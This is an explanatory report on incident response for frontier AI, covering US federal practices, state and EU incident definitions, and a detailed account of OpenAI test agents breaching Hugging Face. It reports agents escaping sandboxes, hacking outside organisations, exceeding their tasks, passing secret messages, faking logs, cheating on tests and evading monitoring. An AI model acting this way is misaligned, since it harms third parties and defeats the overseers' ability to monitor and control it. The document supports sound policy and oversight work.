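# Incident response between frontier AI developers and governments, and whether toolkits change behaviour

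## What an incident response protocol is and who takes part in it

Incident response is the work of noticing that a computer system has gone wrong, stopping the harm, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. Organisations have done this for ordinary computer networks for decades. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also have to do it when their own model does something dangerous or unauthorised. Governments take part because the harm may affect people outside the company, and sometimes the government's own systems.

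Incident response became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred.

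An incident response protocol is an agreed sequence of steps, roles and deadlines for handling an incident, here between a developer and a government. A toolkit or playbook is a document of ready-made steps, checklists and templates that an organisation may adopt, usually voluntarily. The two overlap a good deal, and people use the words loosely. But a company can write a playbook alone without sharing it, while a protocol needs agreement, because it works only if the official who gets the call expects it and knows what to do next.

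### Reporting, responding and learning

People often confuse reporting an incident, responding to it and learning from it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site instead. It did so 20 times in May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic then reported this to the government. Responding to such an incident means halting the test, finding out what else the model has submitted and undoing it. Learning from it means working out why a test model could reach a live government site, and warning other developers whose tests may have the same flaw.

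The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, made similar distinctions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a government workshop that May. The slides define reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority within a set window after the event, with information typically travelling one way, from company to authority. Response happens in real time, and information has to move in both directions between the company's own teams and the affected parties. The learning part, which the Forum calls information sharing, has no single trigger. Developers, researchers, governments and civil society continuously exchange what they know to prevent the next event.

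Each of these can fail while the others succeed. For example, a company can file its report on time but have no means of stopping the model. The Forum therefore warned governments not to assume that a duty to report will substitute for an ability to respond. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on emergency preparedness, makes the same complaint about current law. California, New York and the European Union require incident reports, but no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Forum has an interest here because it represents companies that would be bound by reporting deadlines, and it argues against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The Future Society wants governments to do more, so its agreement with the Forum makes the warning somewhat more credible.

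### Where the idea came from

The steps come from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first incident response guidance in 1991. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces how that guidance led to Special Publication 800-61 in 2004 and its revisions in 2012 and 2025. The original helped organisations build their first incident response team, while the 2025 revision treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy. The classic cycle has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, called the cycle proven in an abstract that NIST (2026) circulated for the May workshop, but thought every phase needed rethinking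 when the asset under attack is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Industry groups have begun to do that. The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook, *AI Incident Response* (2026), follows the 2025 revision and adds material on how an AI system's provider and customer divide responsibilities.

Cybersecurity guidance mostly assumes an attacker and a victim, so it is less useful to a company whose deployed model turns out to have a capability that nobody found in testing. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, addresses that case. It sets out a framework with four stages, which Tech Policy Press (2024) later summarised. In the first, prepare, the developer works out what could go wrong, writes a playbook of roles and contacts, and sets "triggers", which are conditions that start a response,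 such as an odd pattern of use or an outside report of misuse. In the second, monitor and analyse, staff watch the deployed model and rank incidents by impact and urgency. In the third, execute, the developer contains the incident and brings in regulators and other companies if it is severe. In the last, recovery and follow-up, the developer repairs the fault, checks that the model works again and documents what happened. The framework comes with a toolkit of corrective measures, from blocking single users to withdrawing the model.

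### The ten key practices of October 2026

The US government's fullest version of such a protocol is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices, sorted into five stages. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the federal government's official term for advanced AI since September 2026, so an "SI agent" is what most people would call an AI agent, meaning a model joined to software that gives it tools and lets it act on its own.

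| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Preserve the evidence and analyse it; 6. Limit the unwanted activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Check and tighten containment before agents resume |
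| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

Most of this will be familiar to security engineers because the agencies build on the 2025 revision of SP 800-61 and on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. They combine three of the framework's functions (govern, identify and protect) into a Prepare stage and keep the other three (detect, respond and recover) under their own names. They also make reporting, which the framework treats as part of responding, a separate stage.

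The Prepare stage matters a great deal because a developer can do little in the middle of an incident that it has not built for beforehand. One practice is to write a control policy that sets the intended response to each of several defined scenarios, and to build the infrastructure to carry out those responses automatically. The agencies also want drills, severity scores and a mechanism for rapidly blocking or terminating an agent. They advise developers to design security on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which means planning for their own product much as they would for an intruder. Of the ten technical controls at this stage, nine refer to earlier security guidance. The exception is giving the agent instructions that clearly state the scope of its task and the limits on it.

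For Detect, the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor the model under test, Johnson reported. Developers would have to change their practice to follow this advice. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because the tests produce more data than people can review.

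At the Respond stage, a developer has to preserve evidence as well as stop the agent. Hoefer highlights tamper-resistant logs, which investigators can use to reconstruct what the agent did. Preserving evidence is listed as the fifth practice and shutdown as the sixth. A hasty shutdown can destroy the record, but waiting for a perfect record leaves the agent running. The preparation stage is meant to ease that choice, since an organisation that already logs everything can shut the agent down without losing much evidence.

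The only practice under Recover is for the developer to strengthen its controls and check them before any agent resumes. The agencies want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after staff have explained the risks. A restart is a commercial decision as well as a technical one, which is presumably why the agencies do not leave it to the engineers running the test.

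Under Report, developers share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The agencies ask organisations to consult and apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, so a developer should not wait until everything is running again to contact the government, even though Report is last in the table. Learning has no separate stage and instead happens through root-cause analysis, after-action reports and the public sharing described in practice ten.

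The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they especially had in mind unreleased models and models running with reduced safeguards. The agencies give only one sentence to companies that deploy agents, saying that the practices "may also apply to deployers of such SI agents". In its press release, however, NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices. It also described control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, as possible at any stage, including deployment.

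Several of the encouraged practices, however, assume that the operator owns the whole environment and can rebuild it at will. Examples are using infrastructure once and then discarding it, and letting agents reach only a strict list of approved network addresses. A developer can do that in its own laboratory. The practices fit less well when a customer runs the agent on the customer's machines, with the customer's passwords, because one company may then hold the logs and another control the off switch. *Deployment Corrections* started from models already in use, while the federal protocol that came three years later is firmest about the period before release.

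### The parties

The developer handles most of the response in any of these schemes because it holds the logs and controls the model. Some developers have written their own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, contains early guidelines for the structured safety documentation that the company thinks should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. One of its three parts covers investigating misalignment incidents. Outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research also help developers respond. The October practices encourage partnerships with independent auditors, though critics have asked why OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few small research groups rather than established incident response firms.

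NIST writes the guidance but does not enforce it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked it with bringing AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. Its specialist unit for frontier AI is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly called CAISI. In May 2026, at a workshop that drew more than 400 people, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, laid out two strands of work for NIST, one on attacks against AI systems and one on harm from their misuse or malfunction. NIST published the workshop's findings in November, two and a half weeks after the ten practices came out. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying how responsibilities divide among model developers, deployers and users as future work, so a question that a protocol is meant to settle remained partly open.

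CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. Tech Policy Press named it as the agency for developers to work with in a severe incident. The NSA, through its Super Intelligence Security Center, covers the military side, including national security systems and the companies that supply the Department of War. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, sits above the agencies. In October 2026 it declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Developers therefore received conflicting messages within about a week, with the White House saying "must" and the agencies saying "voluntary".

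Two other authorities receive legally required reports. California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, takes reports of what the state's SB 53 calls "critical safety incidents". The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, takes reports of what the EU AI Act calls "serious incidents" from providers of the most powerful of these models. Neither law makes the authority responsible for containing an incident, which is still up to the developer.

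Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, researches their risks and advises on good practice. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not want to mandate requirements, but hopes that best practice worked out with developers could later inform formal standards. The Frontier Model Forum gives its member companies a trusted channel for exchanging information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory reporting.

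The remaining participants are the people and organisations an incident affects, whom NIST, NSA and CISA call affected third parties. They may see the event before the developer does, so the agencies want developers to keep a channel open for outside reports. A victim can use that channel only if it knows that an AI model was involved and which developer's model it was. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police department learned of it in early October.

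## Which events count as incidents

A protocol between a developer and a government applies only if an event fits the protocol's definition of an incident. Otherwise the developer may still tell officials, but it chooses whom to tell, when and in how much detail. By the end of 2026, US states, the European Union and US federal agencies had each adopted a different definition. In the year's best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Some of the definitions cover that breach, some do not, and lawyers disagree about the rest.

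### California, New York and Illinois

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. A frontier developer has to report any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
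- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An autonomous agent that caused $900 million in damage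 and injured nobody would therefore not meet any of the harm-based categories. Only the deception category can apply before anyone comes to harm, and the law defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "loss of control".

The law requires any developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It also covers unreleased models, since the reporting form asks whether the incident involved internal use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's similar law for relying on a computing threshold, which they think cannot account for AI agents. They prefer criteria based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works. A smaller model with powerful tools may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions.

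Supporters of SB 53 narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One change limited some categories of incident to events that actually result in harm.

New York's original RAISE Act made an incident reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A spokesman for the bill's Senate author told the Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The legislature later repealed that text. The replacement, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's four categories almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence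 Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

The newer laws differ from California's in how sure a developer must be that an incident has occurred. In California, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting part of the RAISE Act, it also begins once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the same test in Illinois. Under this test, developers cannot delay a report until an internal inquiry has removed all doubt. But they still need a reasonable belief that every element of the definition is met, which is a lot to establish for a category as complex as deception.

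### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. One outcome is enough, according to the legal commentary *AI Act incident notification*. A single death would therefore count. A violation of rights would also count, a criterion that has no counterpart in the state laws.

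In autumn 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on what makes an incident "serious". According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, a threshold meant to prevent too many reports. For property, the factors are economic impact, the cultural significance of what was damaged and how permanent the damage is. The draft is of limited help to frontier developers. It explains Article 73 of the Act, on high-risk AI systems, and Freshfields, another law firm, notes that it does not address the separate duty in Article 55 for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

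None of the four outcomes mentions hacking. The Commission has filled this gap with separate guidelines for general-purpose models, which include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that these guidelines are not binding. The reporting template for these models also has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a deadline for reporting such breaches. It has therefore accepted a wider reporting trigger than the one in the statute, though a regulator may find this commitment harder to enforce than a statutory duty.

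The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. A developer could argue that it was only running a laboratory test, while a regulator could answer that it stopped being one when the model reached someone else's servers.

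### The federal definitions

The US federal definition is the only one written after the summer's breakouts. Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen at any stage and need not harm anyone or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies give hacking, unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders as examples.

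An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat actions that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads, as instructed, even if the operator never wanted them. They treat actions that result from a backdoor deliberately built into the model the same way. A break-in that an agent carries out for a criminal is not a control incident either, because the criminal is the operator and directed the agent to do it.

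The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. Prompt injection fits the second description better because an attacker has targeted the agent. The distinction helps investigators decide what to look for. After a prompt injection, they can look for the attacker and the route of attack, but a control incident has no attacker, so they have to look for the fault in the model's training, its instructions or the barriers around it.

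An attack directed by a person and one carried out by an agent acting on its own can look identical at first. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not say until 21 July that the agents were its own. Until then, outsiders could not have known whether a person had directed the attack. A company that waits to classify an event before starting its protocol could lose days, so it makes more sense to begin the response based on what the agent did and classify the event later.

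The agencies' other category, the near miss, covers events that only risked becoming a control incident. Neither definition creates a legal duty, because the practices are voluntary. The White House task force demands immediate disclosure but is less precise about what counts as an incident. Hoefer describes the process it ordered as being for "breaches, hacks, and other incidents", which sets no minimum threshold.

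### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the July breach. It includes data protection law, which can require a report for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Definition | Main elements | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| California: access to model weights | Unauthorised access that results in death or bodily injury | Fails: no injury |
| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Fails: no injuries and limited financial harm |
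| California: loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Fails: no injury |
| California: deception of the developer | Deceptive techniques; outside a test designed to elicit them; materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed, above all on catastrophic risk |
| New York and Illinois | The same four categories | Same result, but neither law was yet in force |
| EU: serious incident | One of four harmful outcomes; model within the scope of the Act | Disputed on both the harm and the status of the main model |
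| EU: Commission guidelines | Includes cybersecurity breaches | Fits, but the guidelines are not binding |
| US federal: control incident | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits | Fits, but the practices are voluntary and came three months later |
| US federal: near miss | A risk of a control incident that did not happen | Does not apply, because the incident happened |
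| UK and EU data protection law | A breach affecting personal data | Depends on the data; needs no human attacker |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that the law is not intended to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

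Only the deception category is open to argument. Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed its elements soon after the breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the evaluation element was arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they might just have used every available means of solving the task, and no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide it.

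In late August, evidence emerged that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. METR and Redwood Research found this in an investigation that OpenAI had allowed, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is hard to explain as just another way of solving the task, and it directly affects the developer's monitoring. The case for deception is therefore stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote or when Snow testified.

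The last element is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. They reasoned that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Greater autonomous hacking ability does raise the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models. However, the agents' conduct closely matches the kinds that SB 53 lists, because they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. Whether July's events materially increased catastrophic risk depends on whether the scale of harm is judged by the damage they did or by what the next such swarm could do, such as cripple a hospital network.

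Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or signals a wider danger until somebody has investigated it. The law requires a report only once those findings have been made, although the report is supposed to help produce them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can check how officials would have applied it.

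### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a Lawfare article, that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The Act defines a serious incident by what an event leads to, so luck affects which events count. At Hugging Face, the intruder took over a server and collected passwords and access keys, so there was a victim with identifiable losses. An agent that escaped in the same way but then moved around the internet harmlessly might show a similar failure of control without producing any of the outcomes the Act lists.

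Whether the model has been released also matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released, but the agents also ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a future breach involves only unreleased research models, the developer will have a stronger argument that the duties never applied.

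Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition covered even the July breach, which led to no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The plain text gives their reading a good deal of support. The best evidence against it is that OpenAI filed a report and the AI Office opened an investigation after judging the report insufficient. But a decision to investigate does not settle what the law means, and a less cooperative developer could contest it.

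Laws written for other purposes cover some of the gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a personal data breach under UK and EU law remains reportable even if no human carried out the attack. This duty is of limited use for AI oversight because it applies only when personal data is involved and falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know whose model broke in. In the United States, public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal information. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that a company may still have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in testing that causes no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm.

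### Other incidents of 2026

State reporting rules did not clearly cover the year's other incidents either. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's models gained access to outside organisations' systems, or the May hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents. By the end of November, an OpenAI agent had also breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, but Fischer and Presta wrote at the time that no breakout had clearly met the state definition.

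In Europe, OpenAI filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. The Next Web found that nobody had explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, given that the agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable harm. Reporting was probably the safer choice for OpenAI while the AI Office was already paying attention. Other companies would not necessarily report a similar event.

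The federal definition is much clearer about which events count. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a good test case, in which Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise. California's deception category would fit this case poorly, since misreading the boundaries of a test is not the same as deceiving the developer. The federal definition does not require deception or bad intent. Gemini went outside the task its operator had set, which is enough if the action was significant.

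The same reasoning applies to the two smaller Anthropic cases, the 20 visa applications on a live government site and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither has a known outcome that the state laws or the EU Act would count as serious. But both were unauthorised communications with outsiders, which the federal agencies list as a possible control incident. A developer might still dispute whether submitting a web form is "significant", a term the agencies don't define.

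### Broad and narrow triggers

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Arnold and Llerena add that a law covering only mass harm will give the government little information that it would not get anyway.

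A duty to report near misses might have given officials some warning of the July breach. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. If that activity carried a foreseeable risk of a breakout, the duty would have required OpenAI to tell officials before agents reached Hugging Face. Officials might not have recognised its importance, however, and OpenAI itself carried on testing.

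Incidents during internal use are also worth counting, because developers tend to have their most capable models before anyone else does and often run them with fewer safeguards to measure what the models can do. A rule that applies only from release would miss any incidents in that period.

The main argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones would produce too many reports. Researchers at the AI companies already suspected far more escapes than the companies had disclosed, and there would be even more near misses. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a cautious company lawyer could classify many of those attempts as near misses. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report developers file. If most reports describe trivial events, staff may take longer to notice a serious one.

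Reporting also takes time when the developer's engineers should be containing the incident, and it can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company can avoid the duty by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

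So far there is more evidence against narrow triggers than against broad ones. The three states' definition created no clear duty to report in a year with many breakouts, while the concern that broad triggers would produce too many reports is a prediction about rules none of these states has tried. The objection that reporting takes too much work is also weak for the reports these laws require. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could write that in an afternoon. The objection would be much stronger if every near miss required a full technical investigation.

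Arnold and Llerena propose two levels of reporting. Companies would file a light report for a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would make more demanding disclosures only for events in today's narrow categories. Companies could group less urgent events into periodic reports with anonymised details, and regulators could adjust the list of reportable events as they learned which ones were informative.

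### Severity scores

With a severity score, a developer can do something similar within a single definition by recording every event that qualifies, ranking it, and doing more for the events that rank higher. The federal agencies recommend that developers establish clear criteria and severity scores for both control incidents and near misses. The two factors they name are what the agent did without instruction and how far it affected internal or external systems. However, they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work, so developers do not yet have a common scale, and two companies could rate the same event differently.

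The EU's reporting template already works as a rough scale because it sets different deadlines for different harms. Disruption of critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline, followed by serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and then other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. This order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity, since a cyberattack or a power grid failure may still be spreading when the report arrives. According to act legal, the amount of detail in a report must also match the severity of the incident.

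The federal agencies' two factors can conflict. At Hugging Face, the agents' conduct was extreme but the damage was limited. A score based mainly on damage would rate the breach fairly low, even though it revealed more about the danger of the models than a more damaging accident with a simple cause might have. The problem is worse for near misses, which by definition cause no damage. A useful scale would have to score conduct separately or account for how bad the event could plausibly have been.

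In the first hours of an incident, only the developer has the information needed to assign the score, and it benefits from a low one. California could reduce that problem by having officials sort the reports themselves, but the definition of an incident would then have to be wide enough for those reports to reach them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

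## How an incident is detected and traced to a model

Before a developer can classify or report an incident, somebody has to notice it (detection) and establish which model caused it and who was running it (attribution). In the Hugging Face breach, this took about eight weeks from the day in May when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem several times in those weeks. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, and the two companies didn't discover until 20 July that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest account.

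### The signals before the breach

OpenAI's research environment gives each agent its own isolated workspace and limits its access to the network. On 8 May an agent in training received a task that it could not complete because it needed online files and had no internet access. It tried to get out and failed, but left a file on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a file it needed, left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. OpenAI later traced the first stray file to 20 April.

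By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. In early July, the people in charge of incident response had still not learned how significant this was.

The first security alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop.

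The tool had worked, and the investigators had found the source within OpenAI two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The mistake was letting the test continue. ExploitGym is designed to make models hack, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so signs of hacking probably looked less alarming there than elsewhere.

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server and it went down. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders soon found that agents had also gained administrator-level control, created an unauthorised account and changed the server's configuration. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, they rebuilt it, stopped giving new research jobs the login that many jobs had shared, and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability. The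 tests resumed on 7 July.

This quickly repaired the compromised server but treated the server as the whole problem. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, though on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A security engineer who finds a stolen administrator account will look for the vulnerability and fix it, but someone who studies model behaviour might have asked why agents on separate tasks were helping each other.

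The repair also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained some of the research agents while the message board and internet access were available, so those agents may have learned to look for such routes. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company's report showed that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Better sensors might have helped with the signs OpenAI missed, but not with the 27 June alert, which staff had already investigated.

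### Two investigations of one attack

Between 8 and 13 July, agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Much of the intrusion happened over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week".

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data and separate real signals from daily noise. Several signals together exposed the intrusion. Staff then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, when it would usually have taken days. They had first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack data. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

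The analysis showed that a swarm of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. Hugging Face could not tell which language model powered the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and published what it knew.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not yet know that its agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

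At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents extended their access inside OpenAI.

At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. It concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise, so OpenAI's monitoring never led it directly to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company might have continued to believe it had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach.

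On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. These matches linked the two investigations, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

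### Why neither company could attribute the attack alone

Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attacker did on its systems. But the agents had worked through other companies' services and other people's accounts, so the trail led first to those intermediaries. The name of an OpenAI server was a valuable clue, but an outsider might not recognise an internal server's name, and attackers can plant misleading ones. OpenAI could recognise the name immediately. It also had records of its agents' activity, but until 19 July it had no particular reason to search them for signs of an attack on Hugging Face.

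Hugging Face, the victim, found out before OpenAI largely because of what each company was monitoring. A stranger collecting passwords on Hugging Face's production systems is abnormal whatever the motive. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be hacking, so a monitor there had to distinguish hacking the assigned target from hacking something else. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on staff's use of coding agents and not on research jobs such as ExploitGym.

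Once the company running the agents was known, investigators still had to determine which of the two models involved had done what. OpenAI's shared login made this harder. Many research jobs use the same login, so investigators cannot identify an agent from a log entry alone. They have to match the entry with records of what each agent was doing at the time.

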